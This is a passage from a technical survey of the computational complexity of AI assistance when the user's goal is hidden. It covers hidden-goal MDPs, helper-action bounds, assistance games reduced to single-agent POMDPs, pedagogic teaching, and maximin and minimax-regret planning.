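An assistant that sets x₂ to the opposite of x₁ always earns 1. If we add a third clause, x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, the best expected reward falls to (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6, and the formula is false. When the coin gives x₁ = 0, one clause requires x₂ = 1 and another requires x₂ = 0, so the assistant can satisfy only two of the three clauses. When it gives x₁ = 1, choosing x₂ = 0 satisfies all three.

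In general, the best expected reward is 1 exactly when the formula is true. If the formula is true, some policy satisfies every clause however the coins land, and so earns 1. If it is false, every policy leaves some clause false after some sequence of flips, and the user might have chosen that clause, so the expected reward is less than 1.

Longer formulas are hard because a choice that looks good now can cause a conflict later. Suppose the assistant sets x₁, the user flips a coin for x₂, and the assistant then sets x₃. The five clauses are x₁ ∨ x₃, x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃, x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃, ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₃. Setting x₁ = 1 immediately satisfies three of them, while setting x₁ = 0 satisfies only two. But after x₁ = 1, the coin has a 50% chance of giving x₂ = 0, in which case one remaining clause requires x₃ = 1 and the other requires x₃ = 0. The expected reward is therefore 0.9. After x₁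 = 0, the assistant can satisfy all five clauses by setting x₃ = 1.

With sixty variables, half of them set by the user's coin flips, the visible state has only 122 possible values. But the coins can fall in about a billion ways, and the assistant may need different replies to many of them.

### A user who gives nothing away

The user's coin flips have the same probabilities under every goal, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal from them. It can rule out some goals by watching the flag. If the flag is still off after the coin gives x₁ = 1, the user's clause can't be one that x₁ = 1 satisfies. But this information never helps the assistant. While the flag is off, it has to try to satisfy every clause that is still false, which it would have had to do anyway, and once the flag is on, the reward is safe and no later choice matters. Fern and colleagues call these instances "quite pathological"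 compared with those that realistic assistants are likely to face. A person who wants to cook a particular dish, for example, usually starts by fetching its ingredients, which gives the assistant useful evidence about the goal.

The assistant learns nothing useful about the goal, but the theorem on averaging rewards still doesn't apply, because it also needs transitions that are the same for every goal. Here, setting x₂ to 1 turns the flag on for one goal and leaves it off for another. One could remove this dependence by storing the values of all the variables in the state instead of the flag. The mean reward would then be the share of clauses that the final values satisfy, and an ordinary MDP solver would find the best policy. With sixty variables, however, that MDP would have more than 2⁶⁰ states. As Littman and colleagues point out, even fully observed planning over a limited number of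 steps is PSPACE-complete if the description lists the features of the world instead of its states.

The proof would still work if the user turned the flag on by an action of their own. Only the user's behaviour would then depend on the goal, so the proof does not require the physical effects of actions to vary with anyone's wishes.

### Why random behaviour matters

POMDPs are easier when both transitions and observations are deterministic, leaving the agent uncertain only about its starting state. Littman showed that these problems are NP-complete over a limited number of steps, and *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) explains and extends his result.

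If there are 1,000 possible starting states, a deterministic action sends each to a single successor, and the observation then sorts the successors into groups. Groups can split or shrink, but their sizes never add up to more than 1,000, so the plan must cover at most 1,000 situations at any depth. A fifty-step plan needs at most 50,000 entries. An algorithm can therefore guess a plan and check it in polynomial time, which puts the problem in NP.

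Finding the plan can still be hard. If a formula has only "exists" variables, the assistant must find a single list of values that satisfies every clause. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, but the list is short and anyone can check it quickly. If the user instead sets every other variable by flipping a coin, one goal is compatible with every sequence of flips. The number of goals then no longer limits the number of branches, so a complete plan may be too long to write down. In Fern and colleagues' theorem, the world is deterministic, but the user's random behavior is enough to make the problem as hard as a general POMDP.

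For an assistant that asks questions, choosing the best ones is a deterministic problem if every user with a given goal would answer each question the same way. Bonet's examples include the game Mastermind, in which a player guesses a secret code and learns how many symbols match, and medical or mechanical diagnosis, in which each test has a fixed result for each fault. The A-or-B assistant faced a tiny version of this problem because its user was truthful. If people sometimes give the wrong answer, the plan has to cover every pattern of right and wrong answers, and the limit on its size no longer applies.

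### When wrong help does no harm

Fern and colleagues looked for a restricted problem closer to real assistance. In a general hidden-goal MDP, the user may behave so incompetently that their actions reveal little about the goal. They may also ignore useful help, and bad help can do damage. A helper-action MDP excludes these cases. The assistant has a helper action matching each user action, and it offers one before each of the user's moves. If the user considers the matching action good for the goal, they take it and the assistant receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the user takes some other good action and the assistant receives 0.

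Examples include a doorman who opens doors for someone crossing a building and a program that offers shortcuts to folders on a computer. Opening the wrong door doesn't make the walk longer. The user would accept every offer from an assistant that knew the goal, so regret in this setting is the number of offers the user turns down.

Exact planning remains PSPACE-complete. In the proof, the assistant's offers set a formula's "exists" variables, and random events in the environment set the others. The user accepts every offer except possibly the last, which they accept only if the secret clause is true. With thirty offers, the best assistant's expected score is 30 if the formula is true and less than 30 if it is false. But any assistant scores at least 29, because the user always accepts the first 29 offers, so searching for the best plan can add at most one point.

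A simple rule, which Fern and colleagues call the coarsened posterior heuristic, comes with a good guarantee. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with what the user has done. At each step, for each action it could offer, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is good. It then offers the action with the largest total. The posterior is "coarsened" because the rule removes goals from the list but doesn't otherwise reweight them. The rule is short-sighted because it only tries to get the next offer accepted.

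Each refusal cuts the total prior probability of the goals on the list by at least half. The assistant offers the action h with the most support, meaning that the goals for which h is good have the largest total probability. If the user refuses h and takes action a instead, the only goals left on the list are those for which a is good and h is not. If the goals for which h is good held at least half the probability, removing them leaves at most half. If they held less than half, so did the goals for which a is good, because a had no more support than h.

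With 1,024 equally likely goals, ten halvings leave a single goal, so the user turns down at most 10 offers. This limit holds however long the task is, even for an episode of 10,000 steps, because the assistant can remain ignorant of the goal for a long time only by making offers that the user accepts.

In general, if the true goal has prior probability P(g), the assistant makes at most log₂(1/P(g)) mistakes. Averaged over the goals, this gives a bound on expected regret:

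expected regret ≤ Σ P(g) log₂(1/P(g))

The right-hand side is the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If one goal has probability 1/2 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy falls from 10 bits to about 6. When successful offers earn different bonuses, the bound is multiplied by the largest bonus.

Even with unlimited computation, an assistant can't always do much better. Fern and colleagues describe a route that forks ten times, with each of the 1,024 goals at the end of a different path. At every fork, the user is equally likely to go left or right, so any assistant makes five mistakes on average. In general, for the worst problem of a given size, their lower bound on the average number of mistakes is half the logarithm of the number of goals. They leave open whether the true limit is closer to this bound or to the full logarithm.

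### The price of a wrong prior

If the assistant uses a prior Q when the goals are actually drawn from P, it is guaranteed to make at most log₂(1/Q(g)) mistakes when the true goal is g. The bound on expected regret rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how badly Q describes data drawn from P. Moderate errors in the prior raise the bound only slightly. If all 1,024 goals are equally likely but the assistant puts half its prior on one of them, the bound rises from 10 to about 11. If it puts 99.9% on that goal, the bound rises to about 20. If it gives the true goal zero probability, the guarantee no longer holds.

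An assistant that doesn't know which goals are common can use a uniform prior. It then makes at most log₂ N mistakes in every episode, where N is the number of possible goals. For a user with thirty yes-or-no preferences, that is at most 30 mistakes. The rule avoids the computation needed to look ahead, but it still has to track every possible goal to update the belief.

The guarantee also holds only if the user never makes a mistake. If someone aiming for one folder clicks on another by accident, the rule removes the true goal from its list and cannot put it back.

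A more basic limitation is that helper-action MDPs exclude problems where mistakes are penalized. The A-or-B problem is one of these, because serving the wrong thing loses points. A short-sighted assistant would compromise there when it should ask. In a helper-action MDP, the user's refusal informs the assistant as an answer to a question would, and the assistant misses only a bonus. Fern and colleagues had no comparable guarantee for hidden-goal MDPs in general.

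### Cases that a fast algorithm can solve exactly

In helper-action MDPs, the difficulty of finding the best policy depends on how many good actions the user can choose from, whether the world is random, and what the assistant optimises.

| User's good actions in each state, for a given goal | World | What the assistant optimises | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Random | Expected reward | PSPACE-complete |
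| Up to a fixed number | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | NP-complete |
| Up to a fixed number | Deterministic | Expected regret | NP-hard |
| One | Random or deterministic | Expected reward | The short-sighted rule is optimal |
| One | Deterministic | Worst-case regret | Polynomial time |

If the user has only one good action in each state, they will take it whatever the assistant offers. The offer affects neither the next state nor what the assistant learns, so the assistant gains nothing by giving up a bonus now for a later one, and the short-sighted rule is optimal. If several actions are good, the user follows any acceptable suggestion, so an offer can steer them onto a path where later moves are easier to predict. The doorman faces a mild form of this problem, because a person crossing a grid of rooms may have two equally short routes.

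For worst-case regret with a single good action, the assistant can draw a tree of all the paths the user might take, one for each goal, and give every node a rank. The end of a path has rank 0. Any other node takes the highest rank among the nodes directly below it, plus one if two or more of them share that rank. The root's rank is the smallest number of mistakes that any assistant can guarantee. The assistant achieves this by always offering the branch with the highest rank, so that each mistake leads to a node of lower rank.

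The route with ten forks has rank 10. If 1,024 destinations instead lie along one corridor, each with its own side door, the rank is only 1, because the assistant can keep offering the next stretch of corridor and be wrong just once, when the user turns off. Both layouts have the same number of goals, and the same entropy if all goals are equally likely, so the entropy bound can be far too pessimistic.

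### What the worst case says about ordinary problems

Assuming P ≠ PSPACE, a PSPACE-completeness proof rules out an algorithm that is fast and exact on every instance. A fast planner for hidden-goal MDPs must therefore restrict the problem or give up exactness. The proof doesn't identify which instances are slow or show that a problem of any particular size is too hard to solve. Lusena and colleagues also qualify their result on approximation. They note that existing algorithms will be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, though nobody can guarantee this in advance. They suggest that testing a planner on examples may be the most suitable way to judge it.

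Requiring an exact solution can also make a problem look harder than it is in practice. Bovy and colleagues show that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-hard even when the agent has a one-half chance of seeing the true state at every step. Their proof depends on the branch where the agent never sees the state, which has a probability of less than one in a billion over thirty steps. The thirty-offer problem was similar, because an exponential search could gain at most one point in thirty.

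Many everyday tasks lack the features that the hardness proofs rely on. A person heading for a folder or a room gives evidence of the goal with every move, and a wrong suggestion does little harm. Fern and colleagues expected short-sighted planning to work well in such cases, and their experiments with users supported this. Other tasks are closer to the hard instances. An assistant that books a non-refundable trip, for example, may have to commit before the traveller has done anything to distinguish one plan from another, and it can't correct a mistake afterwards. As in the proof, the user's behaviour doesn't help because the evidence arrives too late to use.

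These results all treat the user's behaviour as a fixed policy that the assistant can predict but does not help choose. If two agents with separate observations must plan their policies together, the general problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

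## Assistance games reduced to a single-agent problem

In an assistance game, the human and the assistant both plan, as in the office-supplies example, so the solution is a pair of policies. A single planner can compute the best pair, even though this looks much harder than planning for one agent, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't.

### Two players with one reward

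Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by the following parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players observe
- a set A_H of actions for the human and a set A_R for the assistant (R stands for robot)
- a transition function T(s, a_H, a_R, s′), which gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives both players the same reward
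- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

The game starts in a random state with a random value of θ, which never changes. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At each step the two players act simultaneously, and each then sees what the other did. The assistant's policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the human's can also depend on θ. The optimal pair of policies has the highest expected return that the players could achieve if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ.

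Neither player receives a bonus for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach whenever a better-informed assistant will increase her reward by more than teaching reduces it.

In a two-player version of the A-or-B problem, the user can press a left button, press a right button or do nothing, all without penalty. The assistant can serve A, serve B or wait. Suppose they have agreed that left means A and right means B. The assistant waits one step, sees which button the user presses and serves the right thing, for a value of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Asking would give it a value of only 8.5, because asking carries a one-point penalty.

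The opposite agreement, with left for B and right for A, is also worth 9.5. But if the user follows one agreement and the assistant the other, the assistant always serves the wrong thing and the value is −9.5. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes the same ambiguity with a blue and a red button that request a blue or a red object. People tend to settle on the obvious pairing, but the mathematics of the game gives no reason to prefer it.

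### Why separate information is expensive

An assistance game is a special case of the decentralized POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each receives its own observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for even two such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete.

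Their proof uses a tiling puzzle, which specifies a list of tile types, the tile that must go in one corner of a square grid, and which tiles may be neighbours. In the game based on this puzzle, the environment picks two squares of the grid at random and shows one to each player. Each player then names a tile for their square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, break a rule about neighbours, or put the wrong tile in the corner.

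A single player who saw both squares could name any two tiles that fit together, but when there are two players, neither knows which square the other has seen. To avoid losing a point for any pair of squares, they must both follow the same complete tiling, worked out in advance. On a grid with 1,024 squares along each side, the environment needs only 40 coin flips to pick the two squares, but the players need a tiling of more than a million squares. Bernstein and colleagues expect exact algorithms to need doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning time exponential in a quantity that is itself exponential in the size of the problem.

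*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of decentralized problems that range in complexity from NEXP down to P. Letting the agents communicate did not change the worst-case complexity of any class studied, so the easier classes must be easier because of other features of the problem.

The assistance game has a helpful feature of this kind because the human learns one private fact at the start and the assistant learns none. If there are six possible goals, the human has one of six possible pieces of private information, however long the game lasts. In the tiling game, by contrast, each player learns the position of their square one bit at a time, so the number of things they might privately know doubles with every bit.

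### A coordinator that hands out rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this feature to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They adapt a method from Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis's *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). The method introduces an imaginary coordinator that knows only the information that all the players share. According to the tutorial *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), it works for a subclass of decentralized problems.

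The coordinator gives the human a rule δ that assigns an action to every possible θ. It can't just tell her which button to press, because the right button depends on θ.

1. The coordinator looks at the world state and its belief about θ.
2. It chooses a rule δ for the human and an action a_R for the assistant.
3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action δ(θ).
4. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every θ for which δ prescribed a different one.

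The last step is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 0 and 1. Suppose three goals have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the human's rule is to press left for the first goal and right for the other two. If the human presses right, the coordinator drops the first goal and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4.

The coordinator's hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. With ten world states and six goals, there are 60. In a general decentralized POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's private observations. If the human privately received one yes-or-no observation at each of twenty steps, she could have more than a million different observation histories.

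Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator can match the return of any pair of policies in the original game. The coordinator has no information that the assistant lacks, so the assistant can compute the same belief. The assistant's belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, and some optimal pair of policies depends on the history only through the current state and that belief. The players don't need an actual coordinator, because they can solve its problem in advance and then each follow their own part of the solution.

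The reduction also avoids an infinite regress, in which the assistant has a belief about θ, the human has a belief about that belief, the assistant has a belief about the human's belief, and so on. If both players know the rule the human follows, she can calculate exactly what the assistant will conclude from each of her actions.

### The number of rules

The coordinator has few hidden states but many possible actions. A rule makes a separate choice from A_H for every value of θ, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules. The coordinator must also choose an action for the assistant, which gives

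|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

actions in total. In the button example, with three actions for each player and two goals, there are 9 rules and 27 coordinator actions. Three of the rules prescribe the same action for both goals and so reveal nothing. The other six are different codes for telling the assistant the goal. With six goals there are 729 rules and 2,187 coordinator actions, and with twenty goals there are more than ten billion.

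Fisac and colleagues point out that the resulting POMDP is still intractable in general. The reduction does put an upper bound on the game's difficulty, because a planner could try the rules one at a time, which keeps the problem within PSPACE over a limited number of steps. But reducing the game to a hard problem doesn't prove that the game is equally hard, and some of the apparent difficulty is avoidable.

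### Working out the human's reply inside the update

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that avoids listing the rules. The method starts from the assistant's possible plans. A plan σ specifies an action a_R to take now and, for each action a_H the human might take, a plan v(a_H) to follow afterwards. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected return from σ in state s if the true reward parameter is θ.

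Once the planner has fixed σ, it can calculate the future return from each human action:

Q(s, θ, a_H) = Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) α_v(a_H)(s′, θ)

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and α_v(a_H) is the value of the plan that follows a_H. In their version of the game, the immediate reward depends only on the state and θ. If the human follows the rule δ, the expected return under belief b is therefore

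Σ b(θ) [ R(s; θ) + γ Q(s, θ, δ(θ)) ]

with the sum over θ. Each entry of the rule affects only one term of this sum. Changing what the human would do if she wanted soup has no effect on the return if she wants a sandwich, because the plan already fixes how the assistant will respond to every action. The planner can therefore find the best human action for each θ separately:

α_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max Q(s, θ, a_H)

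where the maximum is over a_H. This is the modified Bellman update. For six goals and three human actions, it compares 18 values in each state instead of 729 rules. The planner then has only the assistant's |A_R| actions to choose among. Malik and colleagues proved that the update still finds an optimal policy and that it cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

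In the button example, one plan is to wait, then serve A if the user presses left, serve B if she presses right, and wait again if she presses neither. If she wants A, pressing left is worth 10, pressing right is worth −10, and pressing neither is worth 0, so she presses left. If she wants B, she presses right. After discounting, the plan is worth 9.5 for either goal.

The update can also handle a user who makes mistakes. It replaces the maximum with an average of Q, weighted by the probability that she takes each action. A common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, makes each probability proportional to exp(βQ), so a higher β means a more reliable user. With β = 0.1, a user who wants A presses left with probability 0.67, right with 0.09, and nothing with 0.24. The value of the plan falls from 9.5 to about 5.5.

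In 2018, Malik and colleagues tested the exact algorithm on a cooking game, using a computer with 16 GB of memory. The human wants one of several recipes. At each step, each player can prepare one of two ingredients or do nothing, so each has three actions, as in the button example.

| Recipes | Coordinator actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
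| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three ingredients, the standard update had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

### What remains exponential

The modified update removes the list of human rules, but the assistant still has many plans to compare. With three actions for each player, it has 3 one-step plans. A two-step plan specifies a first action and a one-step plan to follow each of the three possible human actions, which gives 3 × 3³ = 81. There are about 1.6 million three-step plans. Value iteration discards plans that are never the best, but it isn't guaranteed to discard enough of them. The planner must also store a value for every combination of state and goal, and the number of goals can be very large.

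Planning can be hard even when the game lasts a single round. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human sees θ and acts, and the assistant sees her action and responds. With six goals and three actions for each player, the human has 729 policies and the assistant has 27, which makes 19,683 pairs. As in the modified update, fixing the assistant's policy determines the human's best action for each goal, so a planner only has to compare the assistant's 27 policies. But the number of assistant policies grows exponentially with the number of human actions.

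They proved that the problem underlying this growth is computationally hard. Suppose there are a hundred possible goals, fifty dishes the assistant could make, and three buttons. Each dish satisfies some of the goals, and each button can stand for only one dish. The players have to find the three dishes that together satisfy the most goals. This is the maximum coverage problem, and it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result.

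The same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches that fraction when the players repeat the game many times. Adding another option to the assistant's policy helps less when the policy already has good options, and fast approximate algorithms exist for problems with such diminishing returns. The players don't need to agree on a code beforehand, since the assistant can learn from the rewards it receives. Over T rounds, their total shortfall against 63% of the best fixed pair's reward grows roughly as T^(3/4). If they share a codebook that lets the human announce a change of policy, it grows only as √T. For 10,000 rounds, the two shortfalls are 1,000 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

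The human also has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which real users are unlikely to do. θ can change every round in this model, so the result doesn't cover a long task with one fixed goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave that case open.

### How the human teaches

The solutions to the cooking game include actions that would make no sense if the human were working alone. In one version with three ingredients, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts by preparing meat.

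Suppose the human ignores the assistant and chooses at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. If she wants soup, she prepares each of the three ingredients with probability 1/3. If she wants a sandwich, she prepares meat or bread with probability 1/2 each. If the two recipes were equally likely beforehand and she prepares bread, the probability that she wants soup is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4. The assistant is still unsure and sometimes makes the wrong dish.

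In the optimal pair of policies, the human prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the assistant can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because she would otherwise have prepared tomatoes. In the tests with three ingredients, Malik and colleagues found that teams with optimal policies always made the right recipe. When the human ignored the assistant, the teams failed up to half the time.

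Fisac and colleagues had found a similar gap a year earlier, in a kitchen game with four recipes. They compared two teams. In the first, the human acted as if alone and the assistant assumed that she would. In the second, she chose actions partly for what they would reveal, and the assistant expected her to do so. They call the human's behaviour in the second team pedagogic and the assistant's interpretation pragmatic.

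| Simulated human | Pragmatic and pedagogic team | Human acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Very unreliable (β = 1) | 29% | 24% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 2.5) | 70% | 38% |
| More reliable (β = 5) | 97% | 46% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 71% |

The percentages are the teams' success rates. Teaching helped little when the human's actions were mostly noise.

These humans were all simulated. Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that didn't. Participants were told which was which. The robot that expected teaching did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), though it was clearly better when there were five possible recipes, and ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many described behaving the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out wrong recipes as quickly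 as possible. This suggests that some people teach without prompting. However, ten of the participants had a technical background and each task lasted only two steps, so we can't tell from this study how most people would behave in longer tasks.

### Planning against a fixed user model

Solving an assistance game produces a policy for the human as well as the assistant, but a designer can program only the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that assuming control of both players is "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest the solution might help train people to be better teachers.

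The alternative is to assume a fixed user model and compute the assistant's best response to it. If the user's action depends only on the world state and θ, the assistant faces an ordinary POMDP, the hidden-goal MDP, with only |A_R| actions. But if the model describes someone working alone, the assistant will misread a user who is trying to teach it. For example, it would attach no special meaning to her doing nothing.

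Modelling the user as a teacher carries the opposite risk. An assistant that takes inaction as a request for a sandwich may make one for a distracted person who wanted soup. Even the right kind of model can fail if it assumes the wrong amount of human error. In their navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how reliable the robot expected the human to be, and the robot did best with an intermediate setting. It learned nothing from the human's path if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show which was hers.

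Malik and colleagues trained assistants on several user models and paired them with simulated users whose behaviour didn't always match the model. The game had three ingredients and four recipes. When the user acted to teach the assistant, the team made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she made mistakes. When she acted as if alone, the team succeeded about 70% of the time if she made no mistakes and about 40% if she did. These figures average over assistants with right and wrong models, so they show how much the user's behaviour matters but not how much a wrong model lowers the success rate. That effect is easy to calculate in a smaller game.

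### When one action settles the goal

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which the assistant can learn the goal from a single human action and the players can find an optimal pair of policies with very little computation. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have already stacked two blocks. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

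First suppose that the robot is literal, meaning that it assumes the person ignores it. Someone who wants the wide shape must place her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape could do either, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability that she wants the wide shape. If she places a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

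Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling, because the probability can't rise above it however rational the robot assumes the person is. At b = 0.3 the ceiling is 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. The robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the person puts her block on top instead, that spoils the wide shape, so she can't get the wide shape from this robot either way. The same is true whenever b is below 1/3, since the ceiling is then below 1/2.

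Now suppose that the person anticipates what the literal robot will do. The analysis assumes that she expects it to make some mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(expected reward). At b = 0.3, her options are worth:

| Her block | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

If she wants the tall shape, she now has a reason to put her block on top, because removing the robot's doubt makes a mistake less likely. She would therefore choose the side only if she wanted the wide shape. A pragmatic robot that follows this reasoning can infer the goal with certainty from either action. It then places the last block correctly, and the team earns the full 2 points whatever the initial value of b.

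The method stops after this single round of best responses. It starts with a person who ignores the robot, computes the literal robot's response, then the person's response to that robot, and finally the pragmatic robot's response to her. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the resulting pair of policies is optimal for the whole game if two conditions hold, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational:

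- The person's best actions for each goal are different from her best actions for every other goal.
- Signalling costs nothing, so the team earns as much as it would if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The algorithm checks these conditions and finds the policies in a number of steps proportional to |Θ| × |A_H| × |A_R|, so it takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

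The conditions are demanding. Each goal needs at least one action of its own, so distinguishing every combination of thirty yes-or-no preferences would take more than a billion actions. The one-round games of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are hard because they have too few signals to distinguish the goals. The sandwich example also falls outside the class if doing nothing uses up a turn the team needed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only on calculations for the two shapes and two actions, with no human participants.

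The block game also shows what a wrong user model can cost. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it earns 2 points if the person wants that shape and 0 if she doesn't. The pragmatic robot always earns 2 points with people who teach. But people who ignore the robot and want the tall shape will put their block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then misread them and earn 0. The average rewards are:

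| Probability of the wide shape | Robot | People who teach | People who ignore the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Literal | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | Pragmatic | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.05 | Literal | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | Pragmatic | 2 | 1.05 |

At b = 0.3, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than about 14% of people teach. At b = 0.05, the threshold rises to about 89%, because the robot misreads many people to help a few.

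Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pragmatic robots depend more heavily on their user model. They reply that such a robot leaves the person in control even if the model is wrong, because for each goal there is some action that will achieve it. Someone who gets the wrong shape from the pragmatic robot can choose a different first block next time. With the literal robot and a low enough b, no choice of block will produce the wide shape.

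## Planning for the worst possible reward function

An agent that has a set of possible reward functions, but no probabilities it trusts, can choose the policy whose worst result under any of them is least bad. This often takes little more computation than planning with a known reward, as long as the agent can't learn anything about θ. Once it can learn, planning takes much more computation.

### Three cautious criteria

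Maximin return scores each policy by its lowest expected return over the candidate reward functions and picks the policy with the highest score:

max_π min_θ V(π; θ)

Developers who rate an output by the lowest score from several trained reward models apply the same idea.

Minimax regret compares each policy with the best one for the same θ. If V*(θ) is the return of an agent that knows θ, the criterion is

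min_π max_θ [ V*(θ) − V(π; θ) ]

Conditional value at risk still uses a belief. At level α, it is the average return over the worst outcomes whose total probability is α. When α = 1, it equals the ordinary expected return, and as α shrinks, it approaches the worst case.

In the A-or-B problem without the option to ask, the first two criteria give these scores:

| Action | Lowest return | Highest regret |
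|---|---|---|
| Serve A | −10 | 20 |
| Serve B | −10 | 20 |
| Compromise | 3 | 7 |
| Wait forever | 0 | 10 |

Both criteria select the compromise, and no random mixture of actions does better. They give the same result because an assistant that knew the goal would earn 10 in either case, so regret is 10 minus the return.

Suppose instead that serving B to someone who wants it earns only 4. The maximin policy still always compromises, but the minimax-regret policy serves A with probability 0.3 and compromises otherwise. A user who wants A then gets 5.1 on average and a user who wants B gets −0.9, so each gets 4.9 less than the best possible result for that user. Always compromising would leave the user who wants A 7 short.

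Maximin can also let a single user for whom every policy does badly determine the plan. If we add to the original rewards a third possible user, who gets −19 from B and −20 from anything else, maximin serves B, because that raises the lowest return from −20 to −19, even though a user who wants A loses 10. Minimax regret still picks a compromise. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst-case return doesn't distinguish a bad policy from a situation that is hard for every policy.

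Conditional value at risk makes the earlier remark about risk aversion precise. If A has probability 0.6 and the compromise earns 1, serving A has the higher average return, at 2. For α of at least 0.4, the conditional value at risk of serving A is 10 − 8/α, which is below 1 when α is less than about 0.89. An assistant that ignores only the best 12% of outcomes therefore prefers the compromise. In a related approach, percentile criteria, the agent maximises the return it will reach with a chosen probability. According to *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, some versions of that problem can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

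### A linear program for a list of rewards

The theorem on averaging rewards used the weights w(s, a), the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A planner can choose these weights directly. They must be non-negative and satisfy, for every state s′,

Σ w(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ w(s, a) T(s, a, s′)

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side sums over actions and the right side over states and actions. The equation means that visits to a state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Any weights that satisfy it correspond to a policy, which takes action a in state s with probability w(s, a) / Σ w(s, a′).

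For K candidate reward functions with the same transitions, the maximin policy solves

maximise z, subject to z ≤ Σ w(s, a) R(s, a; θₖ) for k = 1, …, K

together with the conditions on w. The objective and every constraint are linear, so this is a linear program, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time. With 1,000 states, 5 actions and 20 reward functions, it has 5,001 variables and 1,020 constraints, apart from the requirement that weights be non-negative.

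Minimax regret over the same list has an extra first step, in which the planner solves K ordinary MDPs to find each V*(θₖ). It then minimises δ subject to V*(θₖ) − Σ w(s, a) R(s, a; θₖ) ≤ δ for every k. A linear program can also optimise conditional value at risk over a finite list, with one more variable per reward function to record its shortfall.

These programs depend on letting the agent randomise. Suppose a deterministic policy must give each of n items, which differ in value, to one of two goals. Deciding whether each goal can receive exactly half the total value is the partition problem, which is NP-complete. A randomising agent can give each goal half the total value in expectation by flipping a fair coin for each item.

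### From a list to a range of rewards

A designer may know only that each reward lies between two bounds, or that one outcome is worth at least as much as another. Such linear constraints define a polytope of infinitely many reward functions.

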